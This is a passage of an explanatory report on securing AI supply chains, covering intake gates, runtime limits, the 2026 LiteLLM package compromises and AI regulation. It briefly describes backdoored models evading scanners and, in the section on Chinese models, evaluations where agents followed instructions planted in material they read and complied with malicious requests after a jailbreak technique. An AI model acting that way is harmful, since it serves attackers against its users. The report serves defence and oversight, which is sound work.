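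| Agreed handling of data | A limit on how long the supplier keeps requests, a ban on training with them, and a right to audit | Very little, so it needs an independent auditor's report |
| Prompt news of faults and breaches | A deadline for reporting incidents, including faults that only degrade the answers | Its own error records |
| Continued service | Notice before termination, export of fine-tuning data and logs, and help with moving | A trial run with another supplier |

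The notice term should cover more than new model versions, because neither the faults at Anthropic nor the altered instructions at xAI involved a new version. The audit term should cover the supplier's subcontractors, since they may handle the same data.

Contracts are mostly private, so it is hard to know how many buyers get these terms. Governments, banks and other large customers have the best chance of getting them, because a supplier may change its standard contract to win a big order. A small firm that signs up online usually has to accept the standard terms. It can still compare suppliers on how long they keep data and how much notice they give before retiring a model, or buy through a cloud company whose standard terms are better.

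A customer of an unofficial reseller may not know who runs the service, and so may have no practical way to enforce a contract. Developers' terms also prohibit reselling access, so a developer could close the reseller's account at any time. Even a well-drafted contract with an official supplier won't help if a government bans that supplier.

In a survey for Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a British white paper, 28% of respondents reported having changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance. Only 18 people from 13 organisations took part, so that would be about five people.

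## How should an organisation run a model it cannot fully verify?

A contract can give an adopter warning of trouble, but neither a contract nor a technical check can exclude every fault. File scanners miss some malicious files, backdoor scanners miss some triggers, and a valid signature is no evidence that a model behaves well. An adopter should assume that something harmful will eventually get in. It needs a fixed procedure for admitting models to keep out what the checks can catch, and it needs limits on what a running model can access to contain what they miss.

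### The intake procedure

The procedure is a series of gates. A model passes each gate only when a named person approves it or it meets a rule that person has set.

| Gate | Evidence needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The task, the data the model will see, and the worst likely result of a wrong answer | Head of the department that wants it |
| 2. Source check | The publisher's identity, confirmed outside the hub, and the licence | Purchasing or legal staff |
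| 3. Isolated download | One exact commit, copied to a machine that holds no passwords or company data | Engineer |
| 4. File scan | Scanner results, and a person's reading of the chat template and any code | Security staff |
| 5. Signature and ancestry check | A valid signature from the expected signer, and weights that match the declared parent | Security staff |
| 6. Behavioural test | Error rates on the adopter's own task | People who do that task now |
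| 7. Approval | The results of gates 1 to 6, tied to the hashes of the files | A named owner who did not make the request |
| 8. Limited release | Results from a few users who still check every answer | The owner and the department |
| 9. Monitoring | Logs, users' corrections, and alarms with agreed thresholds | Operations staff |
| 10. Rollback | A rehearsed return to the last approved version, or to working without the model | Operations staff, without waiting for permission |

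Before they see any results, the people who run gate 6 should write down the highest error rate they will accept. Otherwise they may be tempted to accept whatever rate the model achieves.

At gate 7, the owner enters the model in the registry. The entry should include the hash of every file, the test results, the approved task, the owner's name and a review date. It should also include anything else that affects the model's answers, such as the standing instructions, the numerical precision and the version of the serving software. If any of these changes, the model goes back to gate 6. Production systems should load only files whose hashes are in the registry. For a hosted model, the entry should include the dated version name and a saved set of test answers.

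### Enforcing the gates automatically

Staff under pressure skip manual checks, so a large adopter will want software to enforce gates 3 to 5. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a "promotion gate", a program that examines every outside model, dataset or package before it enters a training or production system:

1. It refuses file formats that can run code when a program loads them.
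2. It verifies the supplier's signed claims, if there are any. Some describe how the supplier made the model, such as the dataset versions and training scripts. Others concern its safe use, such as whether the repository contains code and which permissions the model needs. Each claim includes the hash of the files, so nobody can reuse it for a different version.
3. It runs scanners over the files and packages.
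4. For risky items, it can also take in results from a trial run on an isolated machine.
5. It allows, quarantines or blocks the item, and records why.

In one worked case, a team wants to fine-tune an unsigned model in an unsafe format. The program quarantines the model and records what would release it, such as a safer format or proof of origin. If a trial load then starts unexpected programs, the quarantine becomes a block.

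Tan and colleagues have not measured how much the gate would slow an adopter down. In their position paper, they plan to measure the delay per item, how many items the gate can process at once, how often staff override it, and how often it stops harmless files. They also plan to report coverage, the share of steps in an attack that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100% on coverage, so that score means little without the false-alarm rate.

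The automatic checks are probably quick. A computer that hashes 500 MB a second needs 30 seconds to hash a 15 GB model with seven billion weights. Quarantine is likely to take much longer, because somebody has to investigate each item. If few suppliers sign their models, an organisation with strict rules will quarantine most of the models it receives.

### Limits on a running model

Security teams already use the limits that a model needs. The most basic is least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its job requires. A model that summarises documents only has to read them and return text, so its account shouldn't be able to delete records, send email or run commands. Restricting the account is much stronger protection than telling the model not to do these things, because a backdoor or a planted document can make the model ignore its instructions but can't give the account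 more access.

The model's server should sit in its own section of the network, behind a firewall that admits only the applications that use the model, so that an attacker who takes over the server can't move straight on to the payroll system.

Outgoing connections need limits too. A server that runs downloaded weights usually needs no internet access. If it does, the firewall should allow only a short list of addresses. These limits can stop a theft that no scanner detected, because the stolen data has to leave the server over the network. They work less well if the list includes a site where anyone can post, because the stolen data could go there.

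Short-lived credentials expire after minutes or hours, so a thief has little time to use them, whereas a leaked password that stays valid for years can lead to a breach long after people have forgotten the leak.

Logs let staff find out what went wrong. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, they normally hold requests, answers, retrieved documents, tool use, response times and errors. Systems can also record how heavily users edit the answers, which may reveal a drop in quality before anyone complains. The account the model runs under should not be able to change or delete the logs. Logs can also leak secrets. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sometimes put a user's GitHub access token into a response, where logging software could save it.

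None of these limits ensures that an answer is correct. A summary that leaves out an allergy can harm a patient even if the model stayed within its permissions, so a person or a separate system has to check any output that could have serious consequences.

### How attackers compromised LiteLLM in March

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets an application call models from many suppliers in the same way. It often has access to the keys for all of those services, which makes it an attractive target. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP reached it through a security scanner:

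1. Aqua Security, which makes the scanner Trivy, disclosed a breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials over several days. In Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), Aqua explains that the attackers could have used a credential that was still valid to steal the new ones.
2. On 19 March the attackers compromised Trivy.
3. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy without fixing the version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, write that every build step shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The scanner could read them.
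4. On 24 March the attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 straight to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which Python users install packages. LiteLLM's source code on GitHub stayed clean.

The malware in LiteLLM version 1.82.7 ran when a program imported the affected part of the package. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs at startup. Willison (2026) points out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that this meant the malware could run without the package being imported, as long as it was installed. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address the company didn't own.

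LiteLLM says the two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the site, and its longer time fits the download count better. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would have produced about 68,000 downloads, even if every one had been of a malicious version. PyPI uses the same rate to estimate that 40% to 50% of installations took the newest version because no version was specified.

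The number of victims is less certain. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that the security company CloudSEK estimated 2,500 organisations and over 430,000 automated build pipelines. CloudSEK says these figures are a reconstruction of who was exposed and still need independent verification. Another company, Hudson Rock, linked a 153 GB archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains. The two totals are close, but they may rest on the same data, in which case neither confirms the other.

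### The second attack, in October

LiteLLM rebuilt its release system after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the new safeguards, including signed images and a rule that only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish. On 21 October, attackers still got a malicious version 1.107.0 through this system.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at the company published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform for AI agents. Staff removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. The attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the leak.

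The platform's agents only needed to propose code changes, but LiteLLM had given the platform a GitHub token belonging to an owner of its GitHub organisation. The attacker stole this token and used it to steal similar tokens from two engineers. The attacker then tried to alter the release system through the normal approval process. When that failed, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the approval rules and pointed the system at a lookalike source, Berri-AI/litellm instead of BerriAI/litellm. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could publish urgent fixes. The attacker started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another, and the official system built and signed the malware.

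The release stayed on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be accessed with stolen Amazon credentials.

### What would have protected an adopter

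| Adopter's control | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Installing only an approved hash | Stops the installation | Stops the installation |
| Waiting three days before installing a new release | Stops the installation | Stops the installation |
| Checking the signature | LiteLLM introduced signing afterwards | The malicious release passes |
| Building from the official source code | Avoids the malware | Avoids the malware |
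| Allowing only listed outgoing addresses | The malware runs but can't send data to its server | The same |
| Least privilege | The malware finds fewer secrets | The same |
| Scanning model weights for backdoors | No effect | No effect |

Gate 7 would have stopped both attacks at any organisation that applied it to packages as well as models. In March, LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of the software) was safe because it used fixed versions. In October, the attackers also replaced the Docker images, including the one labelled "latest", so the official image did not protect users unless they had fixed its hash.

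A hash identifies a file more reliably than a version number does. Willison (2026) quotes a July announcement that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. Previously, someone who stole a project's credentials could add a malicious file to an old, trusted release, though PyPI knew of no cases. This is still possible during a release's first 14 days. The common `pip freeze` command records only version numbers, while `uv lock` and `pip-compile --generate-hashes` also record hashes.

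An approved hash doesn't protect an adopter that approves the malicious release while it is new, so PyPI also recommends a waiting period. GMO Flatt Security, which sells a service with a three-day hold, says none of its users were harmed in October, according to @IT's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026). This is the vendor's own claim, but it is plausible because PyPI removed the release within two hours.

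Security firms can discover malware even if everybody else waits to install new releases. In March a user discovered it after installing it, but TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security firms detected the October release within six minutes of publication. Waiting is risky when a new release fixes a dangerous flaw, so Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that update packages automatically, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default.

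Short-lived credentials would probably have reduced the damage, but the October malware could automatically test whether stolen Amazon credentials worked, so a thief might have used some before they expired.

Rolling back a malicious package is harder than rolling back a model that performs poorly. The October malware ran whenever Python started, so even checking for it with Python's installer ran it again. Affected adopters had to rebuild their systems from clean copies and replace every credential the malware could have read. Aqua's experience suggests cancelling all the old credentials at once.

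The scanner at gate 4 is also an outside package. Tan and colleagues list Trivy among the reference tools for two stages of a model's supply chain, yet the attackers got into LiteLLM through a compromised copy of Trivy. An adopter should pin the scanner's version by hash and run it where it can't read any passwords.

### Add-ons for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by running commands or editing files. Users extend agents with add-ons. Many of these are MCP servers, small programs that connect a model to a tool or data source through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. An add-on is ordinary software with its own dependencies, and it may have the same access to files and accounts as the agent.

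The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that the March attack came to light when the package crashed inside Cursor, the AI code editor. LiteLLM warned that agent frameworks and MCP servers could have installed the malicious version as a dependency for people who had never chosen LiteLLM. PyPI's count of 119,000 downloads includes such cases but doesn't show how many came through agents. The October malware also looked for the saved logins of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor.

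An adopter should put add-ons through the same checks as models and stop agents from installing anything from the public internet. It can instead let them install only from an internal store of packages whose hashes it has approved. Each agent should run in an isolated environment with an access token limited to its own task. At LiteLLM, a token that could only propose changes in one repository would have given the attacker far less than control of every repository.

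Sometimes the easiest protection is to do without a package. In May 2026, an attack on more than 170 packages included a malicious version of the French company Mistral's Python package. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service directly over the web and never installs the package. However, LiteLLM has to maintain the code for those calls itself.

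### A hospital summarises patient notes

Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise long patient notes before ward rounds. The model, Rowan-7B, and all the results below are invented.

1. **Request.** A senior doctor asks for summaries that doctors will read beside the full notes. The worst likely error is a missing allergy. The request rules out advice on treatment.
2. **Source check.** The purchasing team follows a link from the developer's own website to its account on the hub, and confirms that the licence allows clinical use. It turns down a volunteer's quantised copy.
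3. **Isolated download.** An engineer downloads one exact commit to a machine with no patient data.
4. **File scan.** The weights are in safetensors format, the repository holds no Python files, and the scanners find nothing. A security analyst reads the chat template and saves a copy for the hospital to use.
5. **Signature and ancestry check.** The developer hasn't signed the model, so the automatic gate quarantines it. The analyst obtains the file hashes from the developer by another route, finds that they match, and compares the weights with the declared parent. The head of security grants an exception for six months and writes down the reason.
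6. **Behavioural test.** Two clinicians compare 300 summaries with the original notes, after staff have removed the patients' names. Four summaries omit an allergy, and the limit was zero. The hospital changes the application so that it copies allergies directly from the patient's record, then tests 300 fresh notes, because the old ones influenced the change. This time there are no serious omissions.
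7. **Approval.** The clinical safety officer approves these exact files, with this template and application, for summaries only.
8. **Limited release.** One ward uses the model for four weeks. Doctors check all 1,120 summaries against the notes.
9. **Monitoring.** Staff track how often doctors correct a summary. An alarm sounds if the server attempts an outgoing connection, since it should make none.
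10. **Rollback.** The ward practises a morning without the model, and the nurse in charge can switch it off.

Even if doctors find no serious omissions in 300 summaries, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, by the same calculation as for a backdoor scanner's false alarms. On a ward producing 40 summaries a day, that rate would mean a serious omission every two or three days. If the doctors also find none in the 1,120 summaries from the limited release, the upper bound falls to about 0.3%. Both bounds assume that the notes are typical and that the doctors notice every omission.

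The server can read notes from that ward but can't change them, and it has no route to the internet. If Rowan-7B had a backdoor, it could still write a misleading summary, but it couldn't send a patient's notes to an attacker.

### Staff time

Clinicians do most of the hospital's work on these checks. If each comparison takes ten minutes, two clinicians who each review 300 notes need 100 hours in total, and the second test doubles that. Hashing the files takes about half a minute of computer time. These figures are illustrative. Tan and colleagues plan to measure the human effort that quarantine creates, but they have no results yet. An adopter can record the hours spent at each gate for its first few models and use that record to plan for the next.

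Later models should cost less, because the hospital can reuse its test notes, internal package store and firewall rules. It should hold back some notes for a final test each time, so that staff don't gradually tune the system to notes they already know.

### A small clinic

A clinic with two doctors and no security staff shouldn't download weights from a hub. It can buy a hosted summary service from an established company, such as the supplier of its patient-record software, and leave gates 2 to 5 and most of the runtime limits to that company. It can skip weight comparison and backdoor scanning. Its registry can be one spreadsheet row listing the product, version, approved use and person responsible.

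The clinic still has to decide which notes the service may see and what the doctors will use the summaries for. It should also test the service on its own notes. Even if it finds no serious error in sixty summaries, the true rate of serious errors could still be nearly 5%. The clinic should therefore ask the supplier for the results of a larger test, and its doctors should keep reading the original note before they prescribe. An outside IT contractor can block staff from installing agents and browser add-ons on computers that open patient records.

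Before signing, the clinic can ask the supplier whether it ever installed LiteLLM 1.82.7, 1.82.8 or 1.107.0, how it found out, and when it replaced its credentials. A supplier that locks its packages by hash and keeps an inventory should be able to answer within a day.

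## What do governments and large buyers require?

A supplier can ignore a clinic's questions about LiteLLM unless a law or contract requires it to answer. Governments have published a lot about AI models and data from outside suppliers since 2025, but much of it is voluntary.

| Type | Example | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The joint guidance led by Australia | Nobody |
| Technical standard | EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |
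| Law | The EU's AI Act | The companies and public bodies it covers |
| Purchasing condition | The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic | Anyone who wants the contract, and often their subcontractors |

### The joint guidance

The Australian Cyber Security Centre published its guidance on AI supply chains on 16 October 2025. It expanded the text in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance is for organisations that build or buy AI systems, and it covers six components.

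| Component | Examples of risks | What the agencies ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Poor quality, poisoning, private details that leak from the trained model | Reputable sources, quarantine and testing, hash checks, removal of sensitive details |
| Models | Malicious code in files, backdoors | File formats that can't run code, a registry of approved versions, regular tests |
| Software | Flawed or malicious packages | Signature checks, malware scans, an inventory of packages, least privilege |
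| Infrastructure | New communication protocols that complicate the network | Separate sections of the network, logging |
| Hardware | Flaws in the drivers and firmware of AI processors | Signed drivers and firmware, a verified start-up process |
| Third-party services | Weak security at the provider, unclear responsibilities | Checks on the provider, and contract terms on data use, audits and continuity |

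The agencies also ask organisations to identify all their suppliers and subcontractors, to require an AIBOM, to work out how an attacker might get in, and to prepare a response plan for incidents in the AI supply chain. Suppliers should report vulnerabilities and incidents as soon as they discover them. For each risk, the agencies provide a question, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" A buyer with no specialist staff can ask a supplier these questions without rewording them.

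The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) asks for outside data to be quarantined and a model's performance to be tested. These are two of the most practical requests, and both date from March, according to the document's list of changes. The section on testing warns that a comparison is worthless if someone has tampered with the reference data. An adopter should therefore protect its test set as carefully as the model.

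The guidance sets no minimum set of measures and doesn't rank them. The agencies leave each organisation to decide which measures come first, based on its own risk assessment, and give the same list to a clinic with two doctors as to a national power company. They do recommend safe file formats wherever possible, because these have few drawbacks, and they admit that training several models on different data to compare the results may be impractical where the risk is low. They also recommend security tools, but concede that it can be hard to verify whether the tools work and leave that judgement to the user.

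Some of the advice is stronger than the evidence for it. The agencies call fine-tuning, pruning and compression effective ways to reduce the risk of malicious changes to a model, but backdoors have survived fine-tuning in several experiments. They also write that attackers are already poisoning training data, but describe no specific case.

### NIST's drafts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, which are requirements such as limiting who can change a file. NIST is now writing "overlays" for AI, each of which selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of use. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity* lists three of these uses: adapting and using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, and using AI agents. NIST also plans an overlay for developers and wants to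 connect it to its existing advice on secure software development (NIST, 2025).

In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an outline of the predictive AI overlay for discussion. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), listed no finished overlay when NIST updated it that month. An adopter can use the outline as a checklist, but a supplier's claim to meet it refers only to a draft.

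Several related documents are also unfinished. Some have unfamiliar titles because the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.

- SP 800-239 covers the security of AI data centres. NIST took comments on the draft until 25 September 2026.
- SP 2400-102 defines types of attack on AI systems and the defences against them, with a focus on agents. NIST (2026) released the draft on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December. The joint guidance uses codes from NIST's taxonomy of attacks to label its risks, so those labels may need updating.
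- A revised guide to handling security incidents is at the planning stage. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that related guidance would cover incidents in the AI supply chain.

NIST's publications are voluntary for private companies, but buyers can make them compulsory. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* explains that federal purchasing rules and FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, already require contractors to implement SP 800-53. Some contracts also require SP 800-161, which covers supply-chain risk. The AI overlays could become compulsory in the same way for suppliers whose contracts name them.

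### ETSI's baseline standard

ETSI published EN 304 223 in January 2026, while NIST's overlays are still unfinished. The standard sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, from design to retirement, under 13 principles. It is based on a British government code of practice from January 2025.

The section on supply chains is more specific than the joint guidance. An organisation that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model has to assess the risk and record why it chose that model, for example because no other supplier offers one. It also has to test a released model again before using it. The hospital in the earlier example also recorded why it granted an exception for an unsigned model.

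EN 304 223 is voluntary. A buyer can write it into a contract, which is simpler than negotiating each requirement, but the contract should also specify who will check compliance. Meeting the standard isn't the same as complying with the AI Act, for which other European standards bodies are preparing separate standards.

### How the AI Act divides responsibility

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the "provider" of a high-risk system, usually the company that sells it under its own name. High-risk uses include recruitment, deciding who gets a loan, and safety functions in medical devices. The provider has to manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and make the system secure. The provider needs information from its suppliers to do this.

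Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk AI system and anyone who supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

The same article can turn an adopter into a provider in three ways:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
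- It makes a substantial change to a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A bank that buys a general-purpose chatbot and uses it to judge individuals' loan applications has changed the system's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. The original supplier normally has to cooperate and hand over information, unless it clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. An adopter should therefore read the supplier's terms of use before building on the product.

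Article 53 of the EU AI Act covers the makers of general-purpose models, such as large language models. They must give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, including its architecture, its licence, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

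### Exemptions for open-source suppliers

Both articles exempt some open-source suppliers. Under Article 25, someone who publishes a tool or component under a free and open-source licence doesn't need a written agreement with everyone who uses it. This exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models.

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the maker of an open-source general-purpose model doesn't have to prepare information for companies that build on the model, provided its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The maker must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk".

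These exemptions spare volunteers paperwork they couldn't handle. But they mean that an adopter may have no legal right to detailed documentation for the open-weight models it downloads, even though it remains responsible for any high-risk system it builds with them. There is a similar gap in documentation for quantised copies. Under the European Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Quantising a model on a home computer takes a tiny fraction of that, so a volunteer who does it normally wouldn't count as a provider.

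### Dates after the Omnibus

The EU postponed part of the Act in 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the law took effect on 27 July and gives the new dates for high-risk systems. The duties in Article 53 began earlier.

| Date | What applies | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Article 53 | Makers of new general-purpose models |
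| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties | The same makers |
| 2 August 2027 | Article 53, for models released before August 2025 | Makers of older general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, including Article 25 | Providers and suppliers of systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and lending |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties, including Article 25 | Providers and suppliers of AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

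Until December 2027, a company that builds a recruitment system can ask its suppliers for the information described in Article 25, but it can insist only if its contract gives it that right. Contracts signed now may still be in force then, so it makes sense to include the terms early.

### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report two kinds of event to the authorities: attackers exploiting a vulnerability in the product, and severe incidents that affect its security. The deadlines run from when the manufacturer learns of the problem:

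1. It sends an early warning within 24 hours.
2. It sends a fuller notification within 72 hours.
3. It sends a final report, due 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or a month after the fuller notification for an incident.

The manufacturer also has to inform affected users. A company that sold a product in the EU containing the malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 would probably have had to report the incident, because incidents that can introduce malicious code into a product count as severe.

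Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to check the outside components they build in, including open-source ones. A hospital that only uses a product has no reporting duty under the Act, and an AI service that runs entirely on the supplier's servers is usually outside it unless a covered product depends on the service. A buyer like the hospital still needs a contract that sets a deadline for reporting incidents.

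### United States

In the United States, no general federal law on AI supply chains binds private adopters. Most federal requirements apply to government agencies and, through contracts, to their suppliers.

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering supply-chain risks such as data poisoning and tampering. A contractor has to comply once the framework is part of both the defence purchasing rules and its own contract. Section 1532 of the act excludes models by name and is covered below with other restrictions on Chinese AI.

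Civilian agencies follow memos from the White House budget office. M-25-22 applies to purchases that agencies advertised from October 2025 on. It tells agencies to avoid dependence on one supplier and to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. M-26-04, from December 2025, adds requirements for language models, including a model card or similar document and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures. None of this applies to private hospitals, but they can ask for the same documents, which suppliers that sell to the government will already have.

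The New York State Department of Financial Services has a cybersecurity regulation for the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses. Since March 2019, the regulation has required these firms to have a written policy on outside suppliers, covering the checks they make and the minimum security they expect. In October 2024, the department explained how the regulation applies to AI suppliers, without adding new duties. An insurer remains responsible for a faulty model even if it came from a supplier.

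Since March 2023, the Food and Drug Administration has required companies seeking approval for a medical device with software and an internet connection to submit a software bill of materials and a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities. This duty falls on the device's maker, not on the hospital. A tool that summarises notes may not count as a medical device, and a software bill of materials doesn't have to describe a model's weights or training data, so a hospital can't assume that the regulator has examined the model.

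### Restrictions on Chinese models

Some rules exclude a model because of who made it. In early 2025, Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices, Texas did the same for state devices, and Italy's data protection authority blocked the company's chatbot over its handling of personal data. Section 1532 of the US defence act requires the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High-Flyer, from its systems, and bars contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon, with some exceptions.

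The bans on devices mainly address hosted services, because DeepSeek's app sends users' data to the company's servers in China. Running the downloaded weights on an isolated machine sends the company no data. Section 1532 covers the model wherever it runs.

NIST's AI centre, CAISI, published an evaluation in September 2025 that compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they read. When evaluators used a common technique for getting round safety training, the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These are serious weaknesses for anyone who plans to give a model control of other software. Adopters can try to reproduce the results, but they aren't evidence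 of a backdoor or of spying, since a careless American developer's model could just as well have the same weaknesses.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used supply-chain powers against an American AI supplier for the first time. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* traces the contract dispute to Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon formally notified the company on 4 March, with immediate effect, then cancelled its contracts and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor.

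The government relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the laws' definitions differ.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
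| Ruling | Against the government, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Effect | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The designation remains in force |

In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record on its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "slim". Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

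The Washington court required only that Hegseth's decision be reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The majority held that FASCSA does not require hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought it does, and would have ruled against the government.

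Another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, criticizes the ruling in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It points out that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version of Claude after delivery. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every supplier trains its own models, and many can update them, so on this reasoning the government could treat almost any AI supplier as a risk. The firm also asks whether a cloud company would become a supply-chain risk by threatening to cut off a customer that doesn't pay.

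On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions. Such requests usually fail, but *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) describes a rehearing as likely because the same court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

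### What defence contractors have to do

Lawyers differ slightly on what contractors must do. Mondaq says contractors don't have to remove Anthropic's products, or certify that they don't use them, until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contracts containing two standard clauses, FAR 52.204-29 and 52.204-30, may already require contractors to find and report any use of Anthropic's products in government work. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the order as an active requirement and also look for indirect uses.

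A contractor should therefore read its contracts for those clauses and list where it uses Claude, including inside other companies' products. Making that list is hard without an AIBOM or a similar record. The order covers work done for the Pentagon, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer write that whether it covers administrative functions outside that work will depend on the case.

### Is origin a sound warning sign?

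A good argument for considering origin is that technical checks leave so much undetected. The effect of a clean backdoor scan can be written as

odds after a clean scan = odds before × (share of backdoors missed / share of clean models cleared)

With the figures from the earlier example, a clean scan multiplies the odds by 0.122 / 0.95, or about 0.13, lowering a chance of one in 1,000 to one in 7,800. If something about a supplier raises the starting chance to one in 100, the chance after the same clean scan is about one in 770. The difference between the two suppliers remains after the scan, so an adopter with good reason to distrust one of them should still distrust it. Both starting figures are invented, and nobody has measured how the real one varies by country.

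Country of origin matters most for hosted models, because an adopter can't see what the supplier does with its requests, and the supplier has to obey the government where it operates. China's intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and a contract with a foreign customer doesn't remove that duty. Other governments can also demand data from companies under their jurisdiction, so a European hospital might have the same concern about an American supplier.

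The argument is weaker for downloaded weights, because the adopter can keep the model offline, limit its permissions and test it. Some problems follow from a developer's home country, such as the censorship that Haselhorst and colleagues looked for in Qwen2.5, but a test can measure those directly. Most of the malicious repositories described earlier came from little-known accounts, and a ban on Chinese developers would not have stopped the one that copied an American company's model card.

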